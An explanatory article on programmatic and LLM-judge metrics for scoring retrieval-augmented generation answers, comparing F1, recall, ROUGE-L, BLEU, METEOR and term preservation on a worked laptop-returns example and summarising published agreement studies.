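# Programmatic and LLM-based metrics for retrieval-augmented generation: what each captures and where each fails

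## What it means to score a retrieved-and-written answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions by first searching a collection of documents and then having a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, write an answer from what the search found. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) lists problems that RAG is meant to help with when language models work from memory alone, including invented facts, outdated knowledge and difficulty with questions from specialised fields. For example, a shop that changes its returns policy can replace one document instead of retraining a model.

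People can read and grade a system's answers, but that is too slow and expensive to repeat every time a developer changes the system. Developers therefore rely on automatic metrics, which turn an answer into a number. Some metrics compute the number directly from the text, for instance by counting the words the answer shares with another text. Others use a second language model to grade the answer.

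### From documents to an answer

*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) describes the standard procedure in two phases. Before any question arrives, the system indexes its documents by splitting them into short passages, or chunks, and running each one through an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. When a question comes in, the system runs it through the same model, picks the few chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's, and puts them in a prompt with the question. The language model writes its answer from that prompt.

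Passage sizes vary. Lewis and colleagues cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words and retrieved five or ten of them per question during training. Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025), in *MTRAG*, a set of 110 test conversations from IBM, used passages of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) with an overlap of 100, and gave the model five. Cutting at a fixed length is crude because it can split a passage mid-thought, as *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out. If the cut falls between a shop's return deadline and its restocking fee, the model may see only the deadline, and its answer will then be incomplete because the search missed the fee.

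A low score on an answer does not by itself show whether retrieval or generation failed, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends judging the two separately as well as together. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2023) had people grade answers for correctness only in cases where retrieval had found the right passage, so that any mistake came from the model.

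### The laptop question

An evaluator can compare an answer with the question, the passages the system retrieved and, if one exists, a reference answer (also known as the ground truth or gold answer). Reference answers take work to prepare. Katsis and colleagues had a model draft each one, and their annotators repaired the draft in 92 percent of the conversation turns.

One small example, from an imaginary shop, will serve for every metric.

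| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | "How long after delivery can a customer return an opened laptop, and what does it cost?" |
| Passage | "Opened laptops may be returned within 14 days of delivery. A restocking fee of 15 percent applies. Unopened laptops may be returned within 30 days at no charge." |
| Reference | "Opened laptops can be returned within 14 days for a 15 percent restocking fee." |
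| Answer A | "You have two weeks to send it back, and we keep 15% of the price." |
| Answer B | "Opened laptops can be returned within 30 days for a 15 percent restocking fee." |
| Answer C | "Opened laptops can be returned within 14 days." |
| Answer D | "Opened laptops can be returned within 14 days for a 15 percent restocking fee. Refunds usually arrive in three working days." |

Answer A is a correct paraphrase that shares little wording with the reference. Answer B differs from the reference by a single number, the one that matters most to a customer on day 20. The wrong figure appears in the passage, but it applies to unopened laptops. Answer C is true but omits the fee. Answer D contains the whole reference and adds a sentence about refunds that may well be true, but nothing in the passage supports it.

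### Four qualities that come apart

An answer is correct if what it says in reply to the question is true. In an example from Adlakha and colleagues, a response to someone who asks for the capital of Canada has to convey that it is Ottawa. If the response also gives Ottawa's population, a grader of correctness ignores the figure. A correct answer can still have other faults. "Within 14 days. Our shops open at nine" gives the right deadline, but it leaves out the fee, strays off the subject and makes a claim about opening hours that the passage does not contain.

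Completeness is whether the answer contains everything it should, so a completeness score can't be interpreted without knowing the standard, and standards differ. AWS's *Use metrics to understand model performance*, the documentation for Amazon's evaluation service, defines it as how well the response answers every question in the prompt. Katsis and colleagues require all the information in the passages that is relevant to the question. Other evaluators list nuggets, short facts that a good answer should contain. The answer "Within 45 days, for a 20 percent fee. Our shops open at nine" is complete by the AWS definition because it replies to both halves of the question, even though both figures are false and unsupported and the last sentence is irrelevant. It would score zero by the nugget standard. Two scores called "completeness" may therefore not be comparable.

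An answer is relevant if it addresses the question and leaves out what does not bear on it. Katsis and colleagues call much the same thing appropriateness. The reply "Within 45 days" is relevant, but it is wrong, has no support in the passage and omits the cost. A grader can judge relevance without knowing the shop's policy, which makes relevance easy to assess but limits what a relevance score can show.

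Faithfulness measures whether the retrieved passages support the answer's claims. "Unopened laptops may be returned within 30 days at no charge" is faithful because it copies the passage's last sentence. But it is useless to a customer with an opened laptop, and it doesn't count as correct, complete or relevant. A faithful answer can also repeat an error in the source. If the shop cut its deadline to ten days last week and nobody updated the document, the reference answer would be false but still faithful.

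Some researchers use the word "faithfulness" more strictly. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, reserve it for cases where the model relied on the document it cites. A model may instead answer from memory and then attach a citation that happens to fit, which they call post-rationalisation. They found that up to 57 percent of citations lacked faithfulness in this sense. A metric that compares finished texts can test whether the cited document supports the answer, but not whether the model relied on it.

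These separations also occur in real systems. Adlakha and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5, "Where are One Direction from?" Its answer named London, England, which matched the reference, and Mullingar, which was true but appeared nowhere in the passage. When no retrieved document contained the answer, the system built by Lewis and colleagues still answered 11.8 percent of questions from one data set correctly. (Those documents may still have held clues, so some of these answers may not have been pure recall.) Katsis and colleagues had people grade answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o on a scale of 1 to 4, and the model got 3.8 for appropriateness, 3.7 for completeness and 3.5 for faithfulness. The gaps are small, but an average of the three would hide that faithfulness was the weakest.

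TREC is a long-running series of retrieval competitions. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes separate layers of assessment for completeness and for attribution, meaning whether the sources support the text.

### Two ways to produce a score, with or without a reference

A programmatic metric applies a fixed computation to the text, so the same answer always gets the same number. An LLM-based metric uses the output of a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade the answer. The model and its prompt together are the LLM judge. Names for the two kinds of metric vary. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock RAG and Model Evaluations now support custom metrics* (2025) uses "programmatic" for measures such as F1, a score for word overlap, and "LLM-as-a-judge" for the other kind. Google Cloud's *Define your evaluation metrics* uses "computation-based" and "model-based".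 Ragas' *Overview of Metrics*, the guide to a widely used toolkit for RAG evaluation, uses "non-LLM-based" and "LLM-based", and warns that a judge might not return the same result twice for the same input. Judges also cost more. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) puts the cost of a prompted judge at roughly a hundred times that of the fixed scorers it tested.

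Embedding similarity is hard to classify as programmatic or LLM-based. It uses a neural network to turn the answer and the reference into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and then measures how close they are. *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, by Mehta, Ojo and Curry, marks BERTScore, the best-known metric of this type, as dependent on an LLM. Google Cloud lists embedding distances among its computation-based metrics, which seems the better choice. The network's settings are frozen, nobody prompts it, and a formula makes the comparison, so embedding similarity is programmatic even though it uses a neural network. Mehta and colleagues do have a point about transparency, though, because nobody can retrace by hand why two embeddings are close, the way they could recount shared words.

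Metrics also differ in whether they need a reference answer. Together, the two distinctions give four kinds of metric, and Adlakha and colleagues tried at least one of each.

| | Reference-based | Reference-free |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic | Token recall: the share of the reference's tokens that appear in the answer | K-Precision: the share of the answer's tokens that appear in the passages given to the model |
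| LLM-based | GPT4-Eval: GPT-4 reads the question, reference and answer and decides whether the answer is correct | LLMCritic: GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 reads the passage and answer and decides whether the answer uses only what the passage contains |

The left column of this table is about correctness and the right column about faithfulness, because without a reference answer, the obvious thing to check against is the retrieved passages, which can establish support but not truth. The metrics in the right column have the advantage of also working on live questions for which nobody has prepared an answer.

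Some metrics can be used with or without a reference. Google Cloud describes a reference as "usually required" for computation-based metrics and "optional" for model-based ones. In the AWS service, the judge scores correctness using a reference if the user supplies one, and without it otherwise. The report labels the score "correctness" in both cases, but the judge can compare the answer with a reference only if it has one. Otherwise it has to rely on what it knows or can infer, and it may know nothing about a shop's private returns policy.

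Evaluators also combine metrics from different cells. The official score in SemEval-2026 Task 8, a competition for conversational RAG systems, was the harmonic mean of a programmatic metric that uses a reference, an LLM-based metric that uses one, and an LLM-based faithfulness metric that does not. A low value pulls down a harmonic mean more than it would an ordinary average. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes an entry with component scores of 0.64, 0.84 and 0.93 and a final score of 0.78. A reader could not tell from the final score alone which component was weak.

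### How researchers express agreement with human graders

To check a metric, researchers usually have people grade a sample of answers and compare their scores with the metric's. The statistics are simple, but it is harder to tell whether close agreement proves that the metric is valid, meaning that it measures the intended quality.

When a metric sorts answers into good and bad, its precision is the share of the answers it rates good that people also rate good, and its recall is the share of the answers people rate good that the metric also rates good. Token recall and K-Precision apply the same idea to words.

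Pearson's correlation measures how nearly two sets of scores fall on a straight line, from −1 (a perfect inverse) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. A metric that always gave half the human mark would get a 1, so a high correlation doesn't mean the marks themselves are right. Spearman's correlation uses ranks instead of scores, so it measures how closely the metric's ordering of answers matches people's. Tied answers each get the average of the ranks they span.

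Kendall's tau also compares the order of items in two lists. It is the number of pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A variant, tau-b, corrects for ties. Ding and colleagues ranked eight automatic scorers by how well each matched human judgements of support, once on a set of short claims and once on a set of long answers. The tau between the two rankings was −0.64, which means that 23 of the 28 pairs of scorers were in opposite orders on the two data sets.

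Cohen's kappa measures how often two graders give the same label, after an allowance for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Fleiss's kappa extends the correction for chance agreement to larger groups of graders, and that correction can be large. In Adlakha and colleagues' study of correctness, two graders labelled each answer and agreed 92.42 percent of the time. But people judged 961 of the 1,200 answers correct, about 80 percent, and two graders who labelled answers at random in that proportion would agree about 68 percent of the time. Fleiss's kappa, which accounts for this, was 76.4 percent.

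## Word overlap with a reference answer

The oldest automatic scores for answers count the words that an answer shares with a reference. Researchers designed several of them to grade translations or summaries and later applied them to question answering. They remain in use because they require very little computation. *FAIR-RAG* (2025), which presents a RAG system based on repeated refinement, treats two of them as standard for question answering but adds grades from an LLM judge.

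### Exact match, recall and F1

Before counting, the program splits each text into tokens, which for these scores are usually whole words and numbers. It also normalises the text so that trivial differences don't affect the score. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) uses a common procedure from a 2016 reading-comprehension test, which converts everything to lower case, then removes punctuation and articles ("a", "an" and "the"). The laptop reference becomes 13 tokens: "opened laptops can be returned within 14 days for 15 percent restocking fee".

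Exact match gives an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference after normalisation, and 0 otherwise. Strict recall is looser and gives 1 if the whole reference appears somewhere inside the answer as an unbroken string. The other scores give partial credit. Suppose the reference has $m$ tokens, the answer has $n$, and they share $c$. (A word that appears twice in the answer but once in the reference counts once.) Then

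$$\text{precision} = \frac{c}{n}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{c}{m}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2c}{m+n}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of token precision and token recall. This equals twice the number of shared tokens divided by the total number of tokens in the answer and the reference, so each answer token that the reference lacks increases the denominator and lowers the score.

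| Answer | Tokens | Shared with reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct paraphrase) | 14 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| B (wrong deadline) | 13 | 12 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| C (no fee) | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| D (unsupported addition) | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

All four answers get 0 for exact match, and only D gets 1 for strict recall.

F1 ranks the answer with the false deadline (B) first and the correct paraphrase (A) last, by a wide margin, because it compares spellings and gives every token the same weight. The deadline is half of what the customer asked about, but it is one token among 13, so getting it wrong lowers Answer B's score no more than writing "may" instead of "can" would. Answer A's "two weeks" means the same as the reference's "14 days", but the phrases share no words. The only token A shares with the reference is "15", and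 only because normalisation deletes the percent sign.

Recall ranks D first, which is reasonable for a correctness score because D contains everything in the reference. But it still gives B 0.92 and A 0.08. C gets 0.62 for leaving out the fee, and that score depends on wording because the fee takes up five of the reference's 13 tokens.

Evaluators can reduce these problems by writing better references. If the reference were just "14 days, 15 percent", a wrong deadline would lower recall by a quarter instead of a thirteenth. Answer B's recall would fall to 0.75, still above the true answers C (0.50) and A (0.25). Evaluators can also list several acceptable answers and keep the best score. Adding "You have two weeks to return an opened laptop, and the fee is 15%" as a second reference raises A's F1 from 0.07 to 0.54, but B keeps its 0.92 from the first reference.

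### ROUGE-L, BLEU and METEOR

F1 also ignores word order. "Opened laptops can be returned within 15 days for a 14 percent restocking fee" swaps the reference's two figures, so both are wrong, but it gets a perfect F1 of 1.00 because it contains exactly the same tokens. Three older scores account for order in different ways.

ROUGE-L, which comes from the evaluation of summaries, looks for the longest common subsequence: the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $L$ tokens, then

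$$P_L = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad R_L = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P_L R_L}{R_L + \beta^2 P_L}$$

where a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on recall. With $\beta = 1$ the formula reduces to $2L/(m+n)$, which is F1 with $L$ in place of $c$. Answers A to D get the same ROUGE-L as F1, because the tokens they share with the reference already stand in the same order.

BLEU comes from machine translation. It computes the precision of single tokens ($p_1$), of pairs of neighbouring tokens ($p_2$), and of runs of three and four, and takes their geometric mean. Precision alone would reward very short answers, so BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty:

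$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{\,1-m/n}\right) \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

In Answer B, the wrong number breaks two of the 12 pairs, three of the 11 triples and four of the 10 runs of four, so one bad token lowers the score more than it does under F1. B's BLEU score is 0.76. Answer C has perfect precision at every length, but the brevity penalty removes almost half its score. Answer A scores zero because it shares no pair of neighbouring tokens with the reference, and a geometric mean is zero whenever any of its parts is zero. For this reason, Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, warn that BLEU can be meaningless for a single sentence. BLEU's designers meant it for totals over a whole test set.

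Banerjee and Lavie's own score, METEOR, first pairs up tokens between the two texts. It matches identical words, then words with the same stem ("computer" and "computers"), then synonyms, and each token can have at most one partner. From the resulting precision $P$ and recall $R$ it takes a mean that leans heavily towards recall. It then reduces the score if the matched tokens are scattered. If $c$ matched tokens fall into $k$ unbroken chunks,

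$$\text{METEOR} = \frac{10PR}{R+9P} \times \left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{k}{c}\right)^3\right)$$

METEOR's synonym step doesn't help Answer A because it pairs single words, and "two weeks" equals "14 days" only as a phrase. "Two" is not a synonym of "14", nor is "weeks" a synonym of "days".

The table below uses the same normalised tokens throughout and counts only identical words as METEOR matches. Published software splits text slightly differently, so its scores would differ a little. The second-to-last row is the reference with its halves reversed, "For a 15 percent restocking fee, opened laptops can be returned within 14 days", and the last row is the version with its figures swapped.

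| Answer | F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct paraphrase) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| B (wrong deadline) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| C (no fee) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| D (unsupported addition) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Halves reversed (correct) | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Figures swapped (wrong) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

Sensitivity to word order improves BLEU's results on the last two rows but worsens those of ROUGE-L, which gives the false sentence a higher score than the true one. All four scores are much higher for B than for A.

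Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR on translations from Chinese by seven systems. They averaged people's grades for each system and correlated them with the automatic scores. Token precision had a Pearson correlation of 0.752 with the human grades, BLEU 0.817, token recall 0.941 and METEOR 0.964, so recall tracked the grades far better than precision did. On individual sentences, however, METEOR's correlation with human grades averaged only 0.331. A score can therefore rank systems well but be a poor guide to any one sentence, because random errors cancel out over 920 sentences. Averaging doesn't remove errors that consistently raise or lower one system's scores. For example, if one question-answering system writes longer answers than another, a score that penalizes length will be unfair to it however many questions the test contains.

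### Human grades for twelve systems

Kamalloo and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023, when language models that answer in full sentences had begun to replace systems that answer in two or three words. They collected answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with short reference answers. Ten of the systems retrieved passages from Wikipedia, and the other two were versions of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, answering from memory. The zero-shot version was given only the question, and the few-shot version was first given 64 sample questions with their answers.

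Two of the researchers graded all 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system had written them. They could use a search engine, and a third person settled the 202 disagreements. The researchers also asked InstructGPT, which was also one of the systems tested, to judge whether each answer was correct given the reference. EMDR² had the highest exact-match score of the 12 systems, and the human graders scored DPR lowest.

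| System | Exact match (%) | F1 (%) | LLM judge (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 27.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 68.4 | 73.1 |

Exact match underrated every system, but by very different amounts, such as 13 points for DPR and 59 for zero-shot InstructGPT. InstructGPT was tested both zero-shot and with 64 examples, using the same underlying model. Exact match put the two versions 21 points apart, while human judges put them 4 points apart. Most of the apparent gain from the examples was probably a change of format, since they showed the model how short an answer should be.

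Across all 12 systems, Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.23 for exact match, 0.37 for F1 and 0.75 for the LLM judge. Ignoring ties, exact match ordered about 41 of the 66 pairs of systems the same way people did, F1 about 45 and the judge about 58, compared with 33 on average by chance.

The InstructGPT judge sometimes accepted long, plausible answers that were wrong, whereas exact match erred by rejecting good ones. People rejected 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers, and 47 of those contained claims the graders could not trace to a source. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of the 47, which is why it ranked the zero-shot version above the few-shot version when people ranked them the other way round. GPT-4, then a new model, accepted nine when used as the judge.

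Kamalloo and colleagues also sorted the 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected. Half (50.3 percent) meant the same as the reference in different words, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar". Another 20.6 percent answered questions for which the reference listed only some of the possible answers. In 15 percent, the answer was more or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for when the 50th star was added to the American flag. About 14 percent were rejected because of faults in the test itself, either ambiguous questions or wrong references. One reference listed the K'iche' as Mexico's largest ethnic group, so a system that correctly answered "Mestizos" got no credit. Better word matching can't fix a wrong reference, and the LLM judges did little better than exact match on these faulty items.

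### Why recall tracks human grades better than F1

Adlakha and colleagues, also in 2023, studied individual answers instead of rankings of systems. They compared people's verdicts on 1,200 answers with a range of scores. The answers came from four models (Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2) and covered questions from three data sets. The first column of figures below is Spearman's correlation times 100. The other two are the average scores of the answers that people judged correct and incorrect.

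| Score | Correlation with people | Average for correct answers | Average for incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 27 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| F1 | 47 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Token recall | 60 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 67 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

ROUGE-L (46) and METEOR (48), which are sensitive to word order, did about as well as F1. Strict recall reached 53. Token recall came close to the 61 scored by an LLM judge built on GPT-3.5, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

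Exact match accepted a wrong answer only once in 239 cases, but it rejected 78 percent of the right ones. F1 was nearly as strict. Nearly half of the answers that people judged correct, 448 in all, had an F1 of 0.3 or less. Adlakha and colleagues classed 60.8 percent of these as "more elaborate answers". For example, when asked at what theatre a composer was a residential artist, Alpaca replied with a full sentence naming the composer, the theatre and the city, while the reference was just "Ars Nova Theater". Token recall fixes this kind of mismatch completely, because the answer contains all the reference's words and the extra ones don't count.

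The next most common category, at 10.8 percent, was open-ended questions, such as "what was the watergate scandal?" Two correct answers to such a question can share hardly any words, and measuring recall does not help. Adlakha and colleagues found that open-ended questions were also the most common category of failure for their GPT-4 judge.

The arithmetic of recall shows what to expect in their smaller categories:

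- If the question asks for a list but each reference holds one item, recall repairs the mismatch. "Vermont and Maine" gets full recall against "Vermont".
- If the answer is more specific than the reference, recall repairs that too. "August 25, 1939" contains "1939". In the opposite case, where the reference has the full date and the answer only the year, recall is one third.
- Synonyms and numerals stay unrepaired. "Four seasons" gets a recall of 0.5 against "4 seasons".
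- An answer that is acceptable but shorter than the reference still loses credit. Some references listed five or six songs when a person would have been satisfied with two.

Ambiguous questions remain a problem as well, unless the reference happens to cover the reading that the model chose.

The choice between F1 and recall can reverse a comparison between models. Adlakha and colleagues ran the same four models on the whole of Natural Questions, along with FiD, an older system trained to imitate the reference answers. By F1, FiD came first of the five with 53.9 percent and Llama-2 came last with 9.8. By recall, Llama-2 came first with 59.3 percent, and FiD had 54.5. Recall agrees better with people on individual answers, which is a good reason to prefer its ranking but doesn't prove that the ranking is right. The researchers had too few models to test whether the rankings matched human ones,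 and recall is biased towards long answers, because a model that mentions more names is more likely to include the right one.

EVOUNA, a larger collection of graded answers, shows similar but milder effects. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) graded the answers of five systems to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. They scored FiD by exact match and the other four systems, which were chatbots and language models, by strict recall, which accepts an answer if it contains any of the listed references. On Natural Questions, these automatic scores put FiD (59.2 percent) ahead of ChatGPT-3.5 (57.9), whereas people put ChatGPT-3.5 ahead, 73.0 to 68.9. On TriviaQA, the automatic scores were about eight points too low for every system, so the ranking of all five matched the human one. On Natural Questions, the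 shortfall ranged from 10 to 17 points, enough to change the order.

### How answer length distorts the scores

The formula for F1 shows how severe the length penalty is. If an answer contains the entire reference, then $c = m$ and

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{m+n}$$

Reference answers in Natural Questions average about two words. With a two-word reference, a correct answer that contains both words gets an F1 score of 0.31 if it is 11 words long and 0.29 if it is 12. Researchers often use a threshold to convert overlap scores into yes-or-no labels. A common threshold is 0.3 for ROUGE-L, which has the same formula as F1 when the shared words are in order. With that threshold, the 11-word answer is marked correct and the 12-word answer is marked wrong. A 100-word answer could pass only if the reference had at least 18 words.

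In an example from *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), the reference is "Sweden". The answer "Sweden" gets an F1 of 1.00, and "The country is Sweden" gets 0.40. (Dropping the article would raise that to 0.50.) The researchers also gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, questions about long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark, changing only the instructions for how to answer. The average F1 was 18.7 percent with one published prompt, 36.1 with another, and 52.9 with a prompt that asked for terse answers. They attribute the whole 34-point difference to wordiness. Two teams that tested the same model with different prompts could easily mistake a difference of that size for progress.

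Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Progress* that this has happened in research on hallucination detectors. A hallucination detector is meant to flag false answers without a reference, using signs such as the low probability the model assigned to its own words. Researchers need thousands of answers labelled right or wrong to test one, and a common shortcut is to label an answer wrong if its ROUGE-L is below 0.3. Janiak and colleagues also labelled the same answers with GPT-4o-mini as judge and compared the results. They measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

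Among the established detectors, the gap was largest for one that uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is. On answers to Natural Questions by Mistral, a small open model, its AUROC was 0.852 with the ROUGE labels but 0.584 with the judge's, which is not much better than guessing. Other detectors' scores fell less with the judge's labels, and a few rose. On answers by Llama, another open model, perplexity did about equally well with either set of labels.

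Length explains much of the inflation. Answers longer than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold, whether or not they were true. The ROUGE labels therefore partly reflected length, and any detector that responded to length looked good. Janiak and colleagues confirmed this by using answer length as a detector. On the same Mistral answers, it scored 0.934 against the ROUGE labels, better than perplexity and every other established method they tried, but 0.634 against the judge's labels. They also lengthened answers by repeating sentences, which adds no information. On Natural Questions, this raised measured performance from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four.

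The same labels distort measurements of the answering model. Mistral's accuracy on these questions rose from 7.8 percent with no examples to 20.9 percent with five when measured by ROUGE, but fell slightly, from 39.0 to 35.8 percent, when measured by the judge. The examples made the answers more similar to the references without making more of them correct.

Janiak and colleagues had three people grade 200 of the Mistral answers. ROUGE caught 95.7 percent of the answers that people considered wrong, but only 40.1 percent of the answers it flagged were wrong. The judge caught the same share, and 73.6 percent of its flags were right. The researchers wanted to learn how ROUGE fails, so they deliberately included cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The figures therefore don't estimate how accurate either method is in general. ROUGE's most common error was to reject a correct answer for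 being wordy. When a model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, it replied with a 12-word sentence ending in "1813". The reference was "1813", so the ROUGE-L score is 0.15. Another model said that a season of a television series had "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so this false answer scores 0.50 and passes.

Some of the problem is the threshold, not ROUGE-L itself. When Janiak and colleagues compared several metrics with the judge's labels, without examples in the prompt, ROUGE had an AUROC of 0.878 on Llama's answers and 0.825 on Mistral's, ahead of BLEU and the embedding metric BERTScore. So it tended to score right answers higher than wrong ones, but 0.3 was a poor threshold for a model that writes long answers. An evaluator who needs a threshold should set it using a sample of graded answers from the system being evaluated, and check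 it again whenever the prompt or model changes.

### Where overlap works, and what recall costs

Overlap works best when a correct answer can take only a few forms. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) provides a recent test. It trains models to give confidence levels that match their accuracy, using a method that samples several answers to a question and identifies which ones mean the same thing. An LLM judge normally decides this for each pair, but the researchers also tried an F1 threshold instead. On HotpotQA, where the answers are short names and dates, the resulting AUROC stayed within 0.019 of the judge's version for all three models. On MS MARCO, where the answers are free-form sentences, it fell by 0.149 for one model and 0.131 for another. The threshold also had to differ by model, with 0.50 suiting two of them and 0.80 the third.

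Word overlap can misjudge even short answers. *ListQA* (2026) tests models on questions whose answers are lists of facts. People marked 3,313 list items as correct or incorrect, and an LLM judge gave the same mark 92.8 percent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.793. A ROUGE threshold agreed with people less often than the LLM judge did.

Listing several reference answers helps, and using patterns as references helps more. Kamalloo and colleagues repeated their experiment with seven systems on 444 questions from a 2002 competition, for which the references are regular expressions, patterns that can accept many variants of a name or date. Pattern matching still scored the systems an average of 9.9 percentage points lower than people did, but it ranked them in the same order except for the two versions of InstructGPT. Writing such patterns takes work, but a shop with a few hundred standard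 questions could do it for deadlines, prices and product codes, where the acceptable forms are easy to foresee.

Containment also has an advantage over a weak judge, because extra text around the answer does not affect it. Bing Chat, Microsoft's 2023 search chatbot, often added such text. On its answers to Natural Questions, Wang and colleagues' strict recall agreed with people 82.3 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for a judge built on GPT-3.5. That judge is long out of date, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. Unlike token recall, strict recall fails when an answer puts the reference's words in a different order. If the reference is "8 September 2010" and the answer says "September 8, 2010", the string is missing but every token is present.

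Token recall is the best default in this family for systems that write full sentences, but nothing an answer adds can ever lower the score. Answer D loses no points for its unsupported sentence about refunds. If it had gone on to say "or within 30 days at no charge", it would have contradicted itself and still had a recall of 1.00. The denial "It is not true that opened laptops can be returned within 14 days for a 15 percent restocking fee" would also have a recall of 1.00. F1 is hardly better here, since it gives the denial 0.84 and D only 0.79. A system that ignored the question and pasted in the whole retrieved passage would get a recall of 0.85, because the passage contains 11 of the reference's 13 tokens.

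This matters most when developers use recall as a target. Tuning a system for F1 will make its answers shorter and tuning for recall will make them longer, possibly without making them more correct in either case. Reporting the average answer length next to the score reveals such a change, but not whether the added words are true or supported. To check for support, Adlakha and colleagues pair recall with K-Precision, their measure of overlap with the retrieved passages.

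## Key terms and overlap with the source passages

Token recall gives "can" and "14" in the laptop reference equal weight. Term preservation instead uses a list of key terms that the evaluator chooses, such as names, numbers and technical words, and is the share of those terms that appears in the answer. K-Precision is the share of all the words in the answer that appears in the retrieved passages.

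### From a list of terms to a score

To compute term preservation, an evaluator chooses the terms, normalises both the terms and the answer, looks for each term in the answer, and takes the share found. If some terms matter more than others, each can have its own weight:

$$\text{term preservation} = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of term $i$, and $f_i$ is 1 if the answer contains the term and 0 if it doesn't.

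Choosing the terms takes the most judgement. Someone who knows the shop's policy might pick "14 days", "15 percent" and "restocking fee" by hand, which is reliable but slow for thousands of questions. A named-entity recogniser, a model trained to label names, dates and amounts, can do it automatically. It would probably find the two figures but miss "restocking fee", because that is an ordinary noun phrase. Recognisers also make mistakes. Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) used one to count the kinds of people mentioned in *CUS-QA*, their set of questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine. They warn that the counts may be inaccurate because they ran an English-language recogniser on non-English names.

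Another automatic method is term weighting, usually with tf-idf, which multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a document by $\ln(N/d)$, where $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $d$ is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore get high weights, and common numbers get low ones even when they are important. Suppose the shop has 1,000 documents, of which 10 contain "restocking" and 500 contain "14". A single use of "restocking" gets a weight of 4.6 and a single use of "14" gets 0.7, although the customer needs the deadline at least as much.

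A program that searches for "14 days" as a string of characters will find it inside "114 days", so it should match whole tokens. The normalisation from the previous section is also risky here because it deletes punctuation, which turns "1.5 percent" into "15 percent" and "section 12(1)" of a law into "section 121".

### The laptop answers, and the cost of each mapping

The table shows the share of terms found in each laptop answer. The second column of scores adds a rule that turns "%" into "percent", and the third also treats "two weeks" as "14 days". The last column keeps both rules but drops "restocking fee" from the list.

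| Answer | Exact terms | With "%" mapped | With "two weeks" mapped too | Figures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct paraphrase) | 0/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| B (wrong deadline) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| C (no fee) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| D (unsupported addition) | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2/2 |

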